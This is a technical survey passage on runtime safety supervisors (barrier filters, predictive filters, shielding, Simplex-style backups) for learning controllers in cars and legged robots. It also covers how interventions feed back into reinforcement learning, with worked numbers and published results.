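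This barrier function works because it includes the stopping distance. It is much harder to find a suitable function for a car that is steering, braking and close to sliding. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* that finding one often takes an expert, and that ordinary barrier filters are "myopic" because they use only the present state. For example, if h measured only the distance to the edge of the road, a car in the middle of a straight road would seem safe at any speed, even just before a sharp bend.

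### Filtering with a prediction

A predictive filter looks further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learners, since most popular learning algorithms have no built-in way to respect limits on states and commands. The filter enforces the limits from outside, so the learner can train as if they did not exist. A basic predictive filter works as follows:

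1. Measure the current state.
2. Search for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to u_L.
3. Require every predicted state to stay within the limits, and the last one to be somewhere the car can remain safe, such as at a standstill.
4. Carry out the first command and repeat the search in the next cycle. If the search fails, continue with the previous sequence.

The condition on the last state avoids the flaw in a one-second plan, because the plan must continue until the car reaches safety. However, the filter has to solve a larger problem in every cycle.

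A predictive filter may also intervene very late. Suppose it runs every 0.1 seconds, the car is 36 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, and the learning controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². The filter reduces this to about 2 m/s², because the car could still stop in time. One step later, the car is 34 metres away at 20.2 metres per second and needs the whole distance to stop, so the filter commands full braking. It has to make this very large change because it made the smallest possible one in the previous cycle. A designer can penalise abrupt commands, but then the filter intervenes earlier.

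Wabersich later worked on a predictive filter for a miniature remote-controlled race car. The filter started with a precomputed region in which the car could always stay safe. It extended this region during the drive by planning backup trajectories, to avoid interrupting fast but safe driving. It kept the car safe during aggressive manoeuvres in two applications, one with a person driving and one with deep imitation learning. The second was probably an easier test than reinforcement learning would have been, because imitation involves less trial and error.

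### A filter tested on a real vehicle

Dallas and colleagues combined the two kinds of filter by moving most of the prediction into training. They trained a neural network to estimate how close a vehicle would come to leaving the road in the next few seconds if driven as well as possible, and used the network's output as the barrier function. To make training more efficient, they concentrated on trajectories that only just stay on the road. During the drive, the filter solved a small optimisation problem in about 3 milliseconds.

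A person then raced a custom-built vehicle around an oval track while the filter adjusted the steering and motor torque. The straights were 20 metres long, the bends had a radius of 12 metres, and the road edges were 3 metres either side of the centre line. The vehicle reached 13.5 metres per second on the straights. Following the centre line through a bend at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of 15 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. The filter cut the torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres before the bends and slowed the vehicle to 9.7 metres per second, which reduced the required acceleration to about 8 metres per second squared.

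The vehicle stayed on the road throughout. In one bend, the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the driver's unmodified commands, the vehicle left the track. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), so the smallest safe change was sometimes large.

This shows that a predictive filter can run fast enough on a real vehicle near its grip limit, but the filter supervised a human driver, not a learning controller. The filter also relied on a learned network, which was fixed and had errors of its own. Among the smaller networks, the failure rate after short training was 30% with the improved method and 66% without it. Longer training reduced the rate to 8%. The safety proof for barrier filters assumes a correct barrier function, which the filter's network only approximates.

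### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding decides when to switch by simulating what would happen if the car followed the learning controller's command for one step and then the backup controller until it was somewhere safe. The supervisor runs this simulation every cycle and allows the command if the simulated path breaks no limit. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, since the previous cycle's check has already shown that the backup can recover.

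Shielding relies on the same argument as black-box Simplex, but it runs the backup controller itself instead of a stored list of commands. Unlike a predictive filter, it needs only a simulation and does not search for the closest safe command. It can therefore only accept a command unchanged or reject it.

The choice of backup path affects what happens after an intervention. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied this using robot arms with fixed policies learned from human demonstrations. Their supervisor always keeps a verified stopping motion ready, as in shielding. It brakes the arm along the path the policy had already planned, instead of pushing the arm aside to avoid an obstacle.

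In three simulated tasks, the arm succeeded in 69% to 72% of runs with this supervisor, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact. With a barrier filter, it succeeded in 4%. Römer and colleagues explain that such filters push the arm into positions that were missing from the policy's training data, where the policy behaves unpredictably. The supervisor's added safety did lower the success rate, since a standard controller without a supervisor succeeded in 91% of runs.

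Similarly, if a filter steers a car around an obstacle and onto the hard shoulder, a controller that has never driven there may make a second mistake. Braking within the lane keeps the car's position familiar to the controller, but not its speed. Römer and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding velocity from their policies, but a driving controller usually needs it.

### Blending two commands

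Blending uses the command u = w·u_L + (1 − w)·u_B, where u_L is the learned controller's command, u_B is the backup's command and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, used blending to avoid abrupt switches. Their example is a heart pacemaker, where a sudden jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. In a car, passengers would feel an abrupt switch as a jerk.

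They tested blending on a one-tenth-scale car driving around a small indoor track. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other detected the lane markings with ordinary image processing and could steer only straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side. Reinforcement learning chose the controllers' weights and the car's speed, with a reward for driving fast while both lane markings were visible and a heavy penalty for leaving the track. The network's weight was 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near bends and 0.80 in bends.

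The blended controller left the track 60% less often than the network alone and averaged about 0.4 metres per second. At the highest speed tested, 0.65 metres per second, it left the track three times in ten laps. The steering network was fixed during these tests. The weights came from earlier training on the same track, so the results don't show whether they would work elsewhere.

The second controller was also not a safe backup. At 0.65 metres per second, it left the track 10 times in the bends over ten laps, while the network left it 8 times. Even a perfect backup would have had little influence at these weights. If the network steers 30 degrees left in a bend and the backup steers 30 degrees right, the car still steers 18 degrees left. Blending can even be dangerous when both commands are good. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command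 may send the car straight into it. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only where a system can tolerate some violations of its limits.

Running both controllers for blending also took longer, at about 130 milliseconds per cycle compared with 80 for either controller alone. Ramakrishna and colleagues calculate the top speed by dividing a safe distance, 0.09 metres on their track, by the cycle time. This gives 0.7 metres per second with blending and 1.1 without it.

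Blending may be more useful for smoothing the change from one controller to the other. In an emergency, though, a gradual change lengthens the stopping distance. Increasing the braking steadily from zero to full over half a second adds about as much distance as a quarter-second delay, or 5 metres at 20 metres per second. When the backup hands control back, the car should already be safe, so a gradual change does little harm.

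### Safety against needless intervention

An intervention rule must balance the risk of missing a danger against the risk of intervening needlessly. In the supervisor by Nezami and colleagues, a wider obstacle makes missed dangers less likely but needless interventions more likely.

The threshold for intervening depends on how much worse a crash is than a needless intervention. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad, the supervisor should intervene whenever the probability of a crash without intervention is above about 1 in 10,000. Just above that threshold, almost every intervention is needless, so a high share of needless interventions doesn't necessarily mean the rule is bad.

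But a needless hard stop can cause a rear-end collision, and frequent interventions also change what the controller learns. A supervisor can reduce these effects by starting with a mild intervention. For example, a filter that only forbids acceleration near the lorry would hardly disturb a passenger. The supervisor could also switch to full braking later, because it would no longer have to allow for the learning controller speeding up. On the slippery road, the switching distance would fall from 79 metres to 73.

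*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for a vehicle with a learned controller that follows a series of waypoints. The monitor checks short-term and long-term safety together. To reduce needless interventions, it tolerates a temporary breach of the long-term condition, so a brief deviation need not trigger the backup.

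Designers can also train the intervention rule with machine learning. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a detailed flight simulator, a learned rule consistently performed better than one written by engineers. In a car, such a rule would be another learned component to verify, in the part of the system that is supposed to be simple.

### Handing back control

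The flight study considered only backups that never return control and left the others to future work. The algorithm by Nezami and colleagues doesn't return control either. Keeping control makes sense if the backup is meant to end the trip, but then a single needless intervention ends it too. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes switching back only when the system is both safe and stable.

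Handing back control as soon as the car is inside the trigger boundary can make the supervisor intervene repeatedly. Suppose V measures how close the car is to the edge of its safety envelope, and the supervisor intervenes when V reaches 0.65. A faulty learning controller raises V by 0.02 per step, and the backup lowers it by 10% per step. One step of the backup reduces V from about 0.65 to 0.59. The learning controller then takes over and brings V back to about 0.65 in three steps. At twenty steps per second, the supervisor would intervene about five times a second, and the car would stay near the edge of its envelope.

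A simple remedy is to use a lower threshold for handing back, such as V = 0.2. Another is a dwell time, during which the backup must stay in control. Cao and colleagues derive it from the rate at which their backup reduces its error. If the error measure starts at E₀, shrinks by at least a factor β in each step and has to fall to δ, the dwell time τ must satisfy:

τ ≥ ln(δ/E₀)/ln β

With β = 0.9, reducing the measure from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 22 steps (ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) = 21.9, rounded up). At twenty steps per second, that is 1.1 seconds, or 22 metres of travel at 20 metres per second. Cao and colleagues used a dwell time of 10 steps on a real four-legged robot whose controller was still learning. Mao and colleagues also use dwell times in SL1-Simplex.

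The formula depends on the backup performing as expected. If the error shrinks by a factor of only 0.97 per step on a slippery road, it is still about 0.26 after 22 steps, five times the target of 0.05, and takes 76 steps to reach the target. A safer rule would require both the minimum time and a measured error below the target.

### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

Rapid switching can make the car unstable, a worse problem than discomfort, even when each controller is stable alone. Suppose p is the car's lateral position error and q is its heading error, both in suitable units. Controller A removes the heading error but creates a position error twice as large, giving p = 2q and q = 0. Controller B removes the position error but creates a heading error twice as large, giving p = 0 and q = 2p.

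Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. Starting from p = 0 and q = 1, for example, controller A gives (2, 0) and then (0, 0). But if A and B alternate, starting with A, the errors go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16), doubling at every step, because each controller creates the kind of error that the other magnifies. Keeping either one in charge for two steps in a row removes the error. Real cars are less extreme, but this is the basic reason for a dwell time.

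The danger also disappears if every controller reduces the same error measure at every step, because the order in which they run then doesn't matter. A supervisor can't verify this for a learning controller that keeps changing, so it has to rely on the backup to recover from every state in which the backup might take over. In Cao and colleagues' design, the ellipsoid around the backup's temporary goal must also stay inside the monitor's safety envelope. Otherwise, the backup could reduce its own error while taking the robot out of the envelope.

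A dwell time makes interventions less frequent, but it doesn't repair a faulty learning controller. In the earlier example, a dwell time of 22 steps would reduce V to about 0.06, but the faulty controller would raise it back to 0.65 about 30 steps later. The supervisor would then intervene every 2.6 seconds instead of five times a second. To avoid this cycle, the supervisor could keep checking the learning controller's proposed commands while the backup drives, much as the 1995 Simplex design tried out new software on live inputs. It would hand back control only after those commands had passed for the whole dwell time.

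Passing this check is only weak evidence that the controller is ready, because its commands have no effect on the car while the backup is driving. The supervisor also needs to limit how often it hands back control. After three interventions in a minute, for example, it could keep the backup in charge and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that can't continue its trip.

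## Letting the controller learn from the supervisor's interventions

Keeping the backup in charge stops a faulty learning controller from repeatedly triggering the same intervention, but it also ends the trip. Several designs since 2019 instead use each intervention to train the learning controller, in the hope that it won't repeat the mistake.

Most of them store experience as records. A record contains a state s, a command a, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. At each update, the learner draws a batch of records and adjusts two networks:

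- The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after command a in state s. It moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π is the current policy and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.
- The policy shifts towards the commands that the critic rates highest.

This procedure also works with commands that the policy didn't choose, so the learning controller can train on what the backup did. An intervention therefore shows both that the learning controller's command was dangerous and that the backup's command was safe. The designs differ in which of these they store.

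### Neural Simplex: penalising rejected commands

The original Simplex architecture had no way to correct the main controller after a mistake. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added one. While the backup drives, the learning controller runs in "shadow mode", in which it keeps proposing commands but none of them reach the machine. In each cycle:

1. The learning controller proposes a command. The supervisor adds some random noise, so that the records cover more possibilities.
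2. The supervisor simulates one step to find out where this command would have led.
3. If the backup could not recover from that state, the record gets a large penalty. Otherwise it gets the normal reward.
4. The record goes into the store, and the learner updates its parameters.

The supervisor collects records all the time, but the learning controller's parameters change only while the backup is driving, so a car built this way would never switch to new parameters in the middle of the learning controller's manoeuvre. Before handing back control, the supervisor can simulate the updated controller for several steps and check that it wouldn't trigger another intervention. Phan and colleagues used this check on a simulated pendulum and a simulated artificial pancreas.

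They never store the backup's commands, partly because a controller trained to imitate a cautious backup may perform worse. A pendulum test gave them a stronger reason. They trained policies for a million steps with each of two learning algorithms, and whenever the learner proposed an unrecoverable command, they carried out and stored the backup's command instead. The trained policies proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. When they stored the rejected commands with a penalty instead, the policies completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable command. Replacing the rejected commands with random safe ones worked no better than replacing them with the backup's. Both replacements probably failed because the critic's training data contained no dangerous commands, so nothing lowered its estimates for them.

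Their largest test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rover had to reach a target in a fixed field of 12 obstacles. After five million steps of ordinary training, it made 10,000 trips under supervision. The supervisor intervened on 456 of them, and the backup drove for 70,974 steps, or about two hours, with one update to the learning controller per step. Phan and colleagues then froze the controller and tested it without a supervisor from 1,000 starting points. After the extra learning, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

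These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. Improvement was slow at first, and after 20,000 updates the controller still proposed an unrecoverable command in 79 runs. The deliberately undertrained pancreas controller needed only 61 updates to go from failing all 1,000 test runs to failing none.

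The car never executes a rejected command, so the outcome recorded for that command comes entirely from simulation. If the supervisor's model simulates a dry road but the car is on ice, a command that would have caused a skid gets a normal reward, and the learner becomes more likely to choose it. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

### The SeC-Learning Machine: storing the backup's commands

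Cao and colleagues' 2024 design, the SeC-Learning Machine (Simplex-enabled safe continual learning), avoids this problem by storing only what actually happened. When V reaches the trigger, the backup takes over for at least the dwell time, and the records for those steps contain the backup's command instead of the one the learning controller proposed. The learner then draws records at random from a single store.

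The learning controller's command is the sum of a fixed feedback term, Fs, and the output of a neural network. Only the network learns, so the replacement value in the record must be the network output that, added to Fs, gives the backup's command. For example, if the backup steers by −0.10 radians and Fs contributes −0.04, the record contains −0.06.

Part of the reward is sᵀHs − s′ᵀPs′. The matrix H is chosen so that sᵀHs is the value of V that a simple model predicts for the next step if the fixed feedback acts alone. The value of V that the machine actually reaches is s′ᵀPs′. This part of the reward is therefore positive when the machine ends up closer to the centre of its safety envelope than the model predicted.

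This reward may explain why the backup's commands helped here but failed on Phan and colleagues' pendulum. Their supervisor blocked each dangerous command before it took effect. Cao and colleagues' supervisor waited until the state reached the trigger, so the store also contained the learning controller's steps towards the boundary and the low rewards they earned. Cao and colleagues' learner had also trained in a simulator beforehand. Neither paper tests this explanation.

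In the simulated cart-pole trials with unfamiliar friction, Cao and colleagues examined the controller after two, three, four and five episodes of learning. A policy has had little time to settle by then, so it was mostly the supervisor that kept the pole and cart inside the envelope. Across five random seeds, learning was also faster and steadier with the supervisor than without it.

They then used a real four-legged robot whose controller had been trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres per second. The robot now had to walk at 0.35. The trigger was V = 0.65 and the dwell time was 10 steps. The robot learned for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, five minutes in total, and stayed within its limits in the five episodes they plotted, including the first. The simulator-trained controller did not keep the robot safe with its parameters fixed or after 20 episodes of learning without a supervisor.

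In the twentieth episode of supervised learning, Cao and colleagues switched off the backup, and the robot still walked safely. This suggests that the learning controller had improved and wasn't just relying on the backup, but the evidence is a video of one 15-second episode.

### The Runtime Learning Machine: correcting the reward

*Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored command with the one the backup used and recalculates the stored reward to match. Recalculating the reward matters if it depends on the command itself. Suppose the reward penalises jerky steering, and the learning controller proposes a violent turn while the backup steers gently. Pairing the gentle command with the penalty for the violent one would make the critic underrate the backup's behaviour.

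The paper also formally defines "lifetime safety", a term already used for the SeC-Learning Machine. It means that a machine that starts in its safe set stays there at every later step, whatever the learning controller does. The paper describes learning in two stages. The controller first learns from the backup how to stay inside the envelope. Interventions then become rare, and the controller can focus on learning to do its task well. Cao and colleagues tested this design on a cart-pole and two four-legged robots.

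They criticise Neural Simplex and similar designs for treating the learning controller as a black box that cannot learn from the backup. This is only partly fair, since Phan and colleagues retrained the controller during interventions and chose not to use the backup's commands. A stronger criticism is that the backup in those designs relies on a fixed model, so it may fail when the environment changes, leaving the learner with neither protection nor a good example to learn from.

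### Real-DRL: two stores of experience

A good learning controller rarely needs the backup, so random sampling from a single store rarely picks the backup's records. If the backup drives for 1% of the time, a batch of 512 records contains about five from interventions. *Real-DRL* therefore keeps two stores, one for the learning controller's experience and one for the backup's. For a batch of L records, the number from the backup's store is

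min(L, ⌈L(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings that the designer chooses. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a state with V = 0.5 gives three records from the backup and two from the learning controller. At V = 1, all five come from the backup. The learner thus concentrates on recovery when the machine is close to danger.

Separate stores should also reduce forgetting. In Mao and colleagues' cart-pole tests, each store held 100,000 records. At 50 steps a second, the store of ordinary experience would fill in about 33 minutes, and new records would then start to overwrite old ones. The backup's records would last until 100,000 newer intervention records replaced them. In a car, this could preserve records of icy roads from one winter to the next.

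In this example of an intervention, a car travels at 10 metres per second with twenty control cycles a second. The limits are 1 metre from the lane centre and 0.2 radians of heading error, the trigger boundary is at 80% of each limit, and V = e² + 25ψ².

1. **Trigger.** The learning controller lets the car drift from 0.77 to 0.81 metres from the centre, with a heading error of 0.08 radians. The car has crossed the trigger boundary, but it is still 0.19 metres inside the limit.
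2. **Preparation.** The backup updates its model and computes its goal and feedback gain, as in the real-time patch described earlier.
3. **Action.** The backup's first command reduces the heading error to 0.06 radians. The car is still moving outwards and reaches 0.845 metres.
4. **Reward.** V falls from 0.816 to 0.804. If the reward is simply the drop in V, it is 0.012.
5. **Storage.** The state, the backup's command, the reward and the next state go into the backup's store.
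6. **Sampling.** With ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and a batch of 100, the learner draws 81 records from the backup's store and 19 from its own.
7. **Update.** The critic adjusts its estimates to fit the batch, and the policy shifts towards the commands that the critic now rates highest.
8. **Return.** Steps 3 to 7 repeat, without a new computation of the gain, until the car is back inside the trigger boundary.

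If the backup keeps turning the car by 0.02 radians per cycle until it points back towards the centre at 0.06 radians, the return takes nine cycles, or 0.45 seconds. By then, the learning controller has received nine updates since it last drove. Unlike in Neural Simplex, the updates continue after it regains control, so this supervisor has to handle a controller that changes while driving.

Mao and colleagues' published algorithm stores the learning controller's step only if the machine stays inside the trigger boundary, so the step from 0.77 to 0.81 metres, which caused the intervention, would go into neither store. V rose by 0.063 in that step, which would have made it a useful example of what to avoid. Their description of the method doesn't mention this exception, and their software may well handle it differently.

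The discount factor could be a bigger problem for a car. Mao and colleagues used γ = 0.9 at 30 steps a second on their robots, so a reward one second ahead counts for only 4% of an immediate one. This is enough for a robot to keep its balance, but a car approaching a stopped lorry at motorway speed has to plan at least five seconds ahead.

### How Real-DRL performed

Real-DRL repeated the SeC result on a real four-legged robot. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds, the learning controller walked safely with its backup switched off. Mao and colleagues also disturbed the supervised robot with kicks, side pushes, communication faults, random errors in its commands, and a weight of about 4 pounds dropped onto its back. The robot stayed safe in the three combinations of these disturbances that they filmed.

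Mao and colleagues tested the new sampling method more directly on a simulated cart-pole. They trained controllers under unusual conditions for only 10% of the learning time, then tested them in those conditions without a backup. From five starting states, the controller trained with two stores was clearly safer than one trained with a single store of the same total size. In another test, the supervisor rarely had to intervene after about 50 episodes, or less than 17 minutes of operation.

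The most ambitious comparison used a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough ground with trees, loose stones and patches of ice. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) had tested a predecessor on a similar course. That predecessor already triggered inside a buffer but still used one randomly sampled store. The table shows how each controller did on the four-waypoint course. All the learning controllers had trained for 4,500 episodes.

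| Controller | Course in the one-store study | Course in the two-store study |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, one store | Finished in 45.4 s | Not tested |
| Real-DRL, two stores | Not tested | Finished in 45.3 s |
| Backup alone | Finished in 59.3 s | Finished in 55.5 s |
| Phy-DRL, no supervisor | Finished in 56.6 s | Collided after one waypoint |
| Neural Simplex | Not tested | Collided after two waypoints |
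| Runtime assurance | Not tested | Fell after two waypoints |

Real-DRL was 18% faster than its backup and used 19% less energy, so the learning controller clearly improved performance. The failures of Neural Simplex and runtime assurance are harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues implemented both themselves, with backups that used fixed models. Real-DRL's own backup also failed when it used a fixed model, so Neural Simplex may have failed because of its backup. If so, the comparison doesn't show which way of learning from interventions is better.

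The table also doesn't show that two stores are better than one, since the finishing times are almost identical. The courses may have differed, but the sampling settings may also explain the similar times. With ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₂ = 0.05, a batch of 512 contained 26 of the backup's records at V = 0 and 31 at V = 1, so the batch hardly depended on how close the robot was to danger. In the cart-pole experiment, by contrast, ρ₁ = 10 and ρ₂ = 0.1, so any V above 0.09 filled the whole batch with the backup's records. Neither experiment tested a gradual change between the two stores.

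Phy-DRL's results are also a reason for caution. This learning controller, which has a safety-based reward but no supervisor, finished one course and crashed on the other after the same number of episodes. The tables give one outcome for each trained controller, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the ranking.

The supervised controller in the one-store study also had a collision after 1,500 episodes. Cai and colleagues had limited the robot's speed and body height but not its distance from obstacles, so it could walk into a tree without violating either limit.

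### CogRun: learning entirely on board

The latest design in this series, CogRun, dates from August 2026. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) argue that the earlier designs depended on a wireless link to a larger computer. CogRun runs entirely on an NVIDIA Jetson carried by the robot. The backup computes commands 200 times a second on the main processor, while the learner runs 20 times a second on the graphics processor. In a car, supervision and learning could therefore continue in a tunnel without a signal.

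CogRun keeps the two stores but uses the records with the highest scores instead of sampling at random. One part of the score measures similarity to the current situation as 1/(1 + distance), so an identical record scores 1 and a record at distance 3 scores 0.25. The other part is higher for kinds of experience that occurred often and recently. If records of one kind appeared Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on steps ago, this part of the score is log(Δ₁^−λ + Δ₂^−λ + …), where λ controls how quickly memories fade. With λ = 0.5, a kind of experience that occurred 4 and 25 steps ago scores log(0.5 + 0.2), or −0.36. If it also occurred one step ago, it scores 0.53.

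One drawback of this ranking is that CogRun deliberately selects similar records, and a batch of near-copies can make learning unstable. Designers of replay stores usually sample at random to avoid this, because neighbouring records are very similar. Another drawback is that CogRun sorts records into kinds by the overall size of the state and command, adjusted for the reward, so a car half a metre to the left of the lane centre could count as the same kind of experience as one half a metre to the right. The similarity score separates the two cases, but the score for frequency and recency doesn't.

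CogRun's second new feature blends the network's command with past commands from the backup. It averages the commands in the backup's records from the current batch, giving more weight to records with higher scores. This average gets a weight of V, capped at 1, and the network's command gets the rest. At V = 0.65, the robot's command is 35% the network's command and 65% the backup average. The aim is to make the learning controller safer before the supervisor has to intervene. As with any blend, the average of two safe commands may be dangerous.

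CogRun's reward also includes a penalty for every step in which the backup is active. This penalty lowers the critic's value estimates for the commands that led to the intervention. It therefore has some of the same effect as Neural Simplex's penalty, but doesn't require simulating the rejected command.

### Handing over inside or outside the limits

Real-DRL triggers its backup before the state reaches the safety limits. On the simulated robot, the switch came at 60% of each limit, which left 40% for delays and recovery. Under the rule Cai and colleagues give for CogRun, the learning controller drives whenever the state is inside the safe set, and the backup takes over only once the state is outside. They also require the state to remain in the safe set at all times, so by their own definition every intervention begins with a violation.

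Some of the safety margin comes from the limits that define the safe set. For the real robot, the safe set requires a distance of at least 1.2 metres from every obstacle, so the backup takes over long before the robot touches a tree. Blending adds some protection, because the backup's remembered commands have full weight by the time V reaches 1, at the edge of an ellipsoid inside the safe set. But these remembered commands are averages of old ones, and nobody has verified them for the current situation. The limit on body height has much less margin. It lets the body sink from 0.30 to 0.15 metres before the backup has to act, and by then the robot may already be falling.

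A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.06 seconds, so the robot's margin would be far too small. A lane limit has the same problem. If the limit is where the wheels reach the lane marking, CogRun's rule lets the car leave its lane before the backup starts to steer. A designer could move the limit inwards, but that would recreate Real-DRL's buffer.

### CogRun's forest and vehicle tests

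The first outdoor task was to walk about 30 metres through a forest with trees, hollows and holes hidden under leaves. Cai and colleagues report that the robot avoided falls and collisions throughout and reached its goal faster after a few tens of episodes. The learning controller chose only the robot's speed and direction, and a separate controller moved the legs.

In the second, harder task, the learning controller had to turn camera features and motion measurements directly into six acceleration commands, on a path of rounded stones and packed dirt. Cai and colleagues compared four methods over 20 consecutive learning runs each. A "dead zone" is a place the robot can reach but can't handle.

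| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The paper gives the Runtime Learning Machine's completed runs as "118/20", which must be a misprint, since the method's nine failures imply 11. Twenty runs per method is a small sample, and the runs aren't independent, because each one continued the learning from the run before. Still, the gap between 19 completed runs and 10 or 11 is large. Cai and colleagues also moved the robot to a leaf-covered forest floor and a narrow cobbled path after only five episodes of learning on the first path. They report that it kept learning safely there, but give no counts.

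Cai and colleagues tested only a simulated three-wheeled off-road robot, which learned to navigate randomly generated forests. The test ran on a powerful desktop computer, so it doesn't show whether a vehicle could do this learning on board. They compared random sampling, ranked sampling, and ranked sampling with blending, using five random seeds and 60 episodes per seed. Ranked sampling earned higher rewards than random sampling, and ranked sampling with blending earned the highest. They don't report how often each version collided, and the higher rewards could have come from faster or smoother routes rather than fewer collisions.

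### Falls under an "assured" method

The forest results are hard to reconcile with earlier claims about Real-DRL. In 2025, Mao and colleagues described its backup as having "assured safety" and concluded that Real-DRL could always guarantee the real robot's safety. A year later, two of those three researchers reported that a robot running Real-DRL lost its balance or hit an obstacle in 9 of 20 runs.

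The forest was a much harder test. The original robot walked indoors and followed a speed command, and in the simulated course a separate navigation module planned the route. In the forest, the learning controller had to handle both balance and obstacles on uneven ground. CogRun's backup added a route planner to the physics-based controller from Real-DRL, but Cai and colleagues don't explain whether the other methods had the same planner. Without it, a backup might keep the robot upright and still walk into a tree, but the missing planner would less easily explain the seven losses of balance.

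The mathematics behind "assured" depends on conditions such as a bound on model mismatch, which loose stones may have broken. These failures therefore don't disprove the mathematics, but they do show that meeting the conditions in one setting is little evidence of meeting them in another, even for researchers who know the method well.

If the backups could always recover, they would prevent falls however badly the learning controller behaved, and none of the four methods would have had any falls. If the backups were comparable, CogRun probably avoided falls because its learning controller got into fewer situations that the backup couldn't handle. Part of its safety would then depend on learned behaviour, which nobody has verified and which a bad update could take away.

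## How supervision changes what the controller learns

A learning controller improves by linking each command to what happens next. When a supervisor alters a command, the result comes from a command the controller didn't issue. How designers record these steps affects how well the controller eventually drives and whether it can drive safely without the supervisor.

### Different commands with the same result

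Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and its safety filter requires it to brake at 1 m/s² or more. The learning controller might propose coasting, accelerating at 1 m/s² or accelerating at 3 m/s². The filter changes all three proposals to braking at 1 m/s², so the car moves the same way and earns the same reward each time. The critic therefore can't learn that accelerating hard was worse than coasting, and the policy gets no training signal towards braking. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

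Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. The first option leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but the critic must learn the filter's effect from data. With the second, the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed command. In the lorry example, a small change to any of the three proposals does not change the executed command, so the policy gets no update from that step. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same for both options. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but suitable remedies removed the difference.

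### Recording an altered command

Suppose the controller proposes accelerating at 3 and the filter makes the car brake at 1. Designers can record this step in three ways:

| Record | Command stored | Reward stored | What the controller can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | +3 | The reward for braking | Proposing +3 is fine while the supervisor is there |
| Executed command | −1 | The reward for braking | Braking is good here, but nothing about +3 |
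| Proposed command with a penalty | +3 | The reward for braking, minus a penalty | Proposing +3 is bad here |

A fixed penalty separates acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction also gives the policy a direction to improve in. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared correction, it is 0.1 for coasting, 0.4 for accelerating at 1 and 1.6 for accelerating at 3. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that penalising interventions improved training in a benchmark on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

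The best record also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in simulations of a pendulum and spacecraft docking. They used the popular algorithms PPO, which learns from its current policy's commands, and SAC, which can also learn from commands from other sources.

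Storing the executed command worked well for SAC on the pendulum, where the controllers scored about 985 out of 1,000 with or without the supervisor. PPO controllers trained with the same record scored 851 with the supervisor and 307 without it, and the unsupervised pendulum left its permitted range after about 65 of 200 steps on average. PPO's updates assume that the current policy chose every recorded command, which is false when the supervisor chose some of them.

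Hamilton and colleagues found that the most effective way to train under supervision was to penalise the controller when the supervisor intervened. Training without a supervisor and penalising actual violations did at least as well overall, but that is an option only where violations do no harm.

### A racing car that learned on the track

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car under supervision. The learning controller received 20 distance readings from a laser scanner and chose a steering angle ten times a second, while the speed stayed constant.

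To build the supervisor, they first calculated the recoverable set for each track:

1. Divide the track into a fine grid of positions and headings, and mark them all as safe.
2. Remove every state from which no steering angle leads to another safe state.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

During training, the supervisor used a model of the car to predict where each proposed command would lead. If the predicted state was outside the set, a backup controller steered towards the centre line instead. The intervention ended the episode and gave a reward of −1, the only reward the learner ever received. Because the episode ended there, the critic's target for the rejected command was −1, and the backup's good steering couldn't raise that target.

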